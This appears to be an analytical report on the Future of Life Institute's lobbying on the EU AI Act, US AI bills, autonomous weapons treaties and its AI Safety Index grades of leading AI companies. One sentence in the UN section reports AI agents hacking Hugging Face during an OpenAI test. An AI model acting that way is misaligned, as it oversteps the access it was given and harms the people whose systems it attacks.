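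The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and required checks on high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so its developer could escape these checks. A company that built a recruitment tool on the model had to ensure the tool met the rules, even though it hadn't trained the model and might not be able to fix it. The Commission initially thought it didn't need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to minutes that Schyns (2023) obtained for *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, an investigation for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

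FLI opened its Brussels office in mid-2021 and pressed for duties on the original developers of general-purpose systems, which it defined as systems that can do, or adapt to, a range of distinct tasks, including some they were not specifically trained for. Its advice for the final negotiations also covered outside assessment and how to divide duties between developers and their customers (Future of Life Institute, 2023).

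| Date | Stage | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | Not covered as a category |
| November 2021 | First draft from the Council, which represents member states | Introduces the category |
| Spring 2022 | French draft in the Council | Developers assess their own systems, under lighter rules than for high-risk AI |
| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Leaves the detailed rules for later |
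| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Sets duties for developers of foundation models, the large models behind chatbots |
| 2024 | Final law | Sets duties for all developers, and more for the most powerful models |

Under the final law, developers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025. The threshold matches the one Aguirre proposed for reporting, but the law sets no upper limit on training compute. In 2023, FLI also wanted outside certification of these models before release, which the law does not require.

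The best evidence that FLI influenced the Act dates from around the time ChatGPT came out. NEWS.am, retelling a Politico report, said FLI had influenced some of the Act's most controversial parts, with Google and Microsoft on the losing side. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a centre-right member of the European Parliament, said FLI's staff were pragmatic and had legal and technical expertise.

The member states put general-purpose AI into the text themselves, a few months after FLI's three-person team arrived. The Council negotiates in private, so outsiders can't tell who persuaded the member states. Google then complained that the French draft "completely shifts the burden" to developers, Microsoft saw no need for a special section, and the US government raised similar objections. The companies were arguably winning when the Council put off the details in December 2022.

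ChatGPT had appeared a week earlier. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission, later blamed its arrival for "enormous time pressure" and apocalyptic fears, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* The article also mentions FLI's pause letter as part of that atmosphere. Some of FLI's critics were lobbying for the same change. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, was a lead author of a brief against exempting the original developers, which the Mozilla Foundation publicised. FLI probably helped to get the category into the law, while ChatGPT's release did more to turn it into binding duties.

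Those duties nearly disappeared in late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy resisted regulating foundation models. FLI campaigned against an exemption, warning in *Protect the EU AI Act* that it could make the law "a paper tiger". The negotiators kept binding rules.

FLI has a somewhat better claim to credit for a smaller change. The 2021 draft banned manipulative AI only if it used "subliminal" techniques. Mark Brakel, who led FLI's work in Brussels, considered this a loophole. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, took up a broader ban, and the final law also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm.

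The companies have kept lobbying since the law passed. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes how they weakened the code of practice for complying with it. The Commission also dropped a separate directive on AI liability, one of FLI's main concerns. In 2026 EU legislators negotiated over delaying parts of the Act, and one round of talks collapsed over machinery and medical devices, according to FLI's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Aguirre isn't very satisfied even with the law as written, because it exempts military AI and does little to stop anyone from developing AGI.

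### Influence and money in Brussels

FLI declared €446,619 in EU lobbying costs for 2024, including salaries and a consultancy, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend*. Its six lobbyists did the work of 3.25 full-time staff. According to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*, the digital industry spends €151 million a year, over 300 times as much, and Meta alone spends more than €10 million. Schyns counted 1,012 lobby meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament had reported by January 2023, including 28 with Google. FLI wasn't in the top ten, all of which had at least nine meetings, though most members weren't required to report theirs.

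It's therefore hard to argue that FLI outspent anyone. The more serious complaint is that it directs lawmakers' attention to unlikely threats at the expense of pressing ones. Politico's report also raised FLI's links to Musk and to effective altruism, a movement to do good as efficiently as possible, many of whose supporters worry about AI. The complaint about attention doesn't fit the AI Act very well, because duties on developers of general-purpose AI help with bias and misinformation as well as loss of control. Gebru's support for such duties is good evidence of this.

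The declared budget probably understates FLI's reach. FLI runs a popular website about the Act, with a searchable copy of the law and a tool that helps companies check their obligations. The site's *About us* page names FLI as its owner. The site is useful, but many people who use it are learning about the law from an organisation that lobbied over it.

### Washington and the states

In October 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited FLI to one of a series of closed forums on AI. In a written statement for the forum, Tegmark introduced FLI as the organisation behind the Asilomar principles and as an adviser to the UN on AI governance. The forums led to a list of policy priorities in 2024, but not to a law on advanced AI.

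FLI came closer in California, where it supported SB 1047. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and they could have been sued for catastrophic harm. Most AI companies opposed the bill, publicly or privately, according to Aguirre. FLI's *Protect what's human* page describes thousands of people posting their stories and signing letters in support. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it targeted the largest models regardless of how people used them. The EU had just chosen to regulate the largest models on that basis. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

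FLI has since had to defend the states' right to pass such laws. Federal preemption is the AI industry's top legislative priority, according to Energy Daily. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to a defence bill failed that December. President Trump then ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. FLI opposed preemption throughout, but so did 40 state attorneys general and many governors from both parties, so the result would probably have been the same without FLI.

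One of those governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida, told state agencies in March 2026 to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. This work has little to do with superintelligence, but it gives FLI a working relationship with a prominent Republican who disagrees with Trump about state AI laws.

Congress had three major proposals on advanced AI before it in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None was law, and none would override stronger state rules. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing FLI wants. It would require approval before release, but FLI also wants approval before development. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people and let the government limit how fast capabilities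 grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act falls well short of FLI's September demands because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

FLI's US lobbying filings total about $450,000 through March 2026, according to the lobbying tracker Congress.wiki. That total excludes FLI's advertising, which costs far more. The industry group Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million in the last five months of 2025, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *KI Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*.

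### Autonomous weapons

FLI's longest-running campaign concerns weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. In July 2015, it published a letter in which thousands of AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They feared these weapons would become as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles. In 2017, FLI hosted another letter, organised by the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh, in which 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Musk, asked the UN to protect people from these weapons.

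Signatories of the 2018 pledge made a stronger commitment, calling for laws against lethal autonomous weapons and promising not to help develop, make, trade or use them. Musk and the three founders of DeepMind signed. But the pledge was voluntary, and Google, which owns DeepMind, dropped its own policy against AI weapons in 2025.

FLI reached a much larger audience with *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film made with Stuart Russell. In the film, unknown attackers use swarms of palm-sized drones against politicians and students. The drones recognise people's faces and kill them with small explosive charges. FLI released sequels in 2021 and 2025 and says that over 100 million people have watched and shared the series.

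Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, objected that the plot needed several unlikely things to happen together. Governments would have to mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, fail to keep them from terrorists and have no effective defence against them. Russell, Tegmark, Aguirre and a colleague replied that the components already existed and that cheap weapons tend to spread.

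The war in Ukraine has since supported parts of both arguments. Russia and Ukraine both build cheap drones in enormous numbers, and some can finish an attack on their own after losing contact with the operator. But nets and jamming stop many of them, and nobody has used swarms for anonymous mass killing. The film predicted cheap, partly autonomous weapons better than it predicted who would use them. FLI's *Artificial Escalation* (2023) applied the same approach to nuclear command, showing AI speeding up a crisis between the United States and China until people can no longer stop it.

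FLI wants a treaty that bans weapons operating outside meaningful human control and restricts all other autonomous weapons. This is its only specific legislative aim in Germany's lobby register, Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), where it declares spending of €0 for 2025. Yet a 2025 entry in the same register lists a contractor arranging meetings with members of parliament and ministry staff on FLI's behalf, so the €0 figure doesn't mean that FLI did no lobbying in Berlin. The contractor may have counted the cost as its own.

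Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly doesn't require consensus, and in December 2024 it backed further talks by 166 votes to 3. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and the United States joined them in 2025. But the assembly's resolutions aren't binding, and a treaty negotiated there might not include the countries most likely to build the weapons.

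Formal negotiations still hadn't begun by late September 2026, when FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders. Ministers and UN officials there called on countries to start negotiating a binding treaty at the convention's review conference in November. Any decision at that conference needed the consent of Russia and the United States.

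### Summits and the UN

FLI has also tried to influence international rules on AI more generally. It took part in the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. That summit and its successors have produced declarations and voluntary company promises but no binding limits. In April 2025 Brakel, by then FLI's policy director, contributed to a conference in Singapore, according to SCAI's *Mark Brakel* (2025). The conference produced the Singapore Consensus, which Tegmark helped write. It lists research priorities for assessing AI risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. Like FLI's first open letter, it asked for more research and didn't ask anyone to stop developing AI, so researchers from rival countries could agree on it fairly easily.

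The UN debate of September 2026 was more urgent. That summer, AI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, and a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing", and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

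Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing but wanted enforceable rules, and responded with the four demands in the September statement. Most of the leading companies are American, so Trump's refusal makes a global licensing system unlikely for now. But the EU could exclude unsafe companies from its own market without American consent, and that market is large enough that companies might comply to stay in it. A smaller country that tried this would probably lose access to the best AI.

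## The AI Safety Index and how it grades companies

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, outside experts grade the leading AI companies on their safety practices. FLI hopes that the publicity will create "reputational pressure" to improve, in the words of the index's two-page summary (2026). Unlike licensing AI companies, publishing the index doesn't require a government that is willing to act.

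The Summer 2026 edition came out in July and covers nine companies. FLI chose them mainly by how well their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which is probably why it included the French company Mistral.

### From evidence to grade

FLI's staff gather evidence, mostly from company documents and news reports, and organise it under 37 indicators in six domains. Risk assessment covers whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and whether outsiders check the results. The current harms domain covers scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use. Safety frameworks are a company's written rules about which dangers should trigger which safeguards. Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance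 includes legal structure and protection for whistleblowers, and information sharing includes openness about models, incidents and public policy.

FLI also sends each company a survey, which had 35 questions this time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and passed it to seven unpaid reviewers, most of them university researchers. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise.

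Nobody has to score the indicators one by one. A reviewer reads the evidence for a whole domain, decides how much each part matters, and gives each company a letter. FLI converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains. The Future of Life Institute scorecard gives these results:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
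|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
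| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic's six domain grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The two differ because FLI averages the exact domain scores and rounds down only when it assigns letters. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) printed the exact scores. In that edition, a 2.68 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7.

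This means a small change in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score slipped from 2.31 in Winter 2025 to 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. (FLI's text still gives it a C+.) Each domain had at least three reviewers in Winter 2025, and in a domain with only three, one reviewer giving a B- instead of a B+ would be enough to cause that drop. If FLI rounded to the nearest grade instead, six of the nine companies would get a higher letter. Anthropic would have a B-, and only Mistral would fail.

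### What the reviewers found in 2026

The most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each weakened or dropped a pledge to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic, for example, used to commit to pausing on its own, but now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do.

A company can reasonably argue that its promise to stop should depend on other companies stopping too, since stopping alone may just give the lead to a less careful company. But if every company's promise depends on the others, none of them has to stop first. Two rival states face the same problem in the game theory paper that Aguirre co-wrote.

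Existential safety was the weakest domain, and no company scored above a D+ in it. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". That's true, but detection would be much more useful if the companies still had firm commitments to stop when they found a problem.

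Reviewers also noted that no company had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model helps people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time.

Some serious criticisms hardly show in the grades. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet its grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-. Its grade for current harms rose by the same amount, even though FLI had just added military use to that domain and reviewers criticised Anthropic for it. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, drew attention to the contradiction. Reports had linked Anthropic's technology to a missile strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know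 how the military had used the system, and that a human had made the final decision. The reviewers also gave Anthropic credit for good benchmark results and for its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but a single letter grade doesn't let readers weigh these things differently.

### Changes since 2024

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) covered six companies. The best grade was a C, and Meta got an F. FLI cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 for the summer 2025 edition, so the 2024 grades aren't really comparable with later ones.

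| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Survey answers | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
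| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |

The top three companies have kept their order, and Anthropic's score has barely changed. Among lower-ranked companies, the grading method probably explains much of the movement. DeepSeek went from an F to a D and back to an F without publishing a safety framework. FLI had admitted in Summer 2025 that its approach was "rather Western-centric", and in the next edition it gave reviewers a guide to Chinese AI regulation. The guide may explain DeepSeek's rise, but reviewers still had it when DeepSeek's grade fell again.

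Domain grades also can't always be compared directly between editions. In Winter 2025, FLI moved lobbying from governance to information sharing, and Google DeepMind's governance grade rose from a D to a C-. The company had also told FLI more about its whistleblowing policy, so it's hard to say how much of the rise reflected real improvement.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in 2026, but only 0.07 points had separated those places in the winter. xAI's fall was much larger. Reviewers criticised the company over reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of people, including minors. It also didn't answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, paid for most of FLI's first grants, but the Index shows no sign of favouring his company.

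### Problems with the method

FLI acknowledges that it relies mainly on what companies choose to publish. It can't verify their claims, and it often can't tell a company that does little about safety from one that does a lot but doesn't disclose it. The index leaves out some important practices, such as spending on security against model theft, because companies rarely disclose them. FLI also concedes that benchmarks miss many real harms and that reviewers' backgrounds affect their judgement.

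The index relies on disclosure, which favours companies that cooperate with FLI. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are about FLI itself: whether a company answered the survey, and whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement. Rewarding survey answers is defensible, because they give the public information it wouldn't otherwise have. Rewarding endorsement is harder to defend, because a company could have excellent safety practices and still think that a ban on superintelligence is bad policy. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, these two could shift a company's overall score by up to 0.14, several times the drop that lowered OpenAI's grade from a C+.

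The reviewers' independence is also open to question. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of them share FLI's concerns about advanced AI, naming Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. On FLI's results page, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous."

Some reviewers also have financial links to FLI. Its 2024 grants supported Russell's Berkeley centre and Encode, which another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded and leads. Russell and Revanur have been on the panel for all four editions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a reviewer in both 2025 editions, had previously worked with Russell on research that FLI supported. There may be other links that outsiders can't see, because some of FLI's money has gone through a donor-advised fund.

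FLI says it chose reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". It seems to mean ties to the companies, since in 2024 it said it had preferred academics to people from industry for this reason. Ties to the companies matter more than ties to FLI, but FLI should still disclose its grants to reviewers next to their names. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether reviewers with links to FLI grade differently.

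These links probably affect how harsh the grades are more than how the companies rank. Someone who gets money from FLI has no obvious reason to prefer Google to OpenAI, but might find it awkward to report that the industry is doing fine. The Winter 2025 scores allow a partial test of this. Removing existential safety, the domain closest to FLI's own cause, leaves all eight companies in the same order and raises Anthropic's score from 2.67 to about 2.96, just short of a B.

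Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk. Mistral has a point about some indicators. Companies score better on one of them if they prevent users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once the weights are public. But FLI also gave companies credit for releasing weights, at least in Winter 2025, because it treated this as support for outside safety research. Releasing weights also doesn't prevent Mistral from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, or from answering a survey.

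### Effects on the companies

Max Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and that the number of replies showed they cared. The number of companies responding rose after Summer 2025 but has since stayed at five, and there is no independent evidence about the internal discussions.

Whether companies follow FLI's recommendations is a better test of its influence. In Summer 2025 it urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had already done. A year later only Anthropic had done so, though Google DeepMind and Meta had given FLI some details of theirs. FLI may have contributed to Anthropic's decision, but new laws and voluntary codes were also pushing companies to disclose more.

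The Index seems to have achieved little on harder requests. FLI asked every company for a concrete plan to control the AGI it hopes to build, and the reviewers still don't think anyone has a credible one. The four companies also weakened their pause pledges while FLI was grading them. A company can publish a document with little effort, but a binding promise to stop could make it fall behind its competitors, and a bad grade from FLI is unlikely to outweigh that risk.

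### Anthropic and the November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) while racing to develop it first. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible.

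The published list included three people from FLI: Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Jason Van Beek, FLI's chief government affairs officer. Jaan Tallinn, an FLI board member and early investor in Anthropic, was not on it. FLI promoted the statement on its website, quoting a line about Anthropic's political influence that isn't in the published version and may come from an earlier draft.

FLI had been friendlier in February, when Tegmark commended Anthropic, along with OpenAI and researchers at other companies, for opposing AI that kills without meaningful human control (*Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum*, 2026). In July, FLI's reviewers had ranked Anthropic first.

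Ranking first is consistent with the statement, because a C+ doesn't mean a company is safe. Mowshowitz (2026) had written a few weeks earlier in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough.

Tegmark's comments are harder to reconcile with the Index. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on self-improvement. The reviewers had described both Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards it, and had given them the joint best grade for existential safety. Tegmark could reply that the Index has no indicator for how much a company speeds up the race, and that a company with better safeguards than its rivals could still do more harm if it makes everyone move faster. That position is coherent, but it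 means the Index leaves out something that FLI's chair considers crucial.

FLI also accused Anthropic of weakening efforts to regulate AI, although its July report had credited the company with generally positive engagement on policy. Aguirre called on Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improvement immediately and to push for laws that would make its competitors stop too. Amodei's proposal to let governments block risky training partly meets the second demand but not the first.

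The statement creates a problem for the next edition because Krueger, a current reviewer, signed it, as did Hadfield-Menell. The Center for AI Safety also supplies some of the benchmark results that reviewers use to grade current harms. FLI could ask Krueger not to grade Anthropic, or publish each reviewer's grades so readers can see how much one signatory affects the results.
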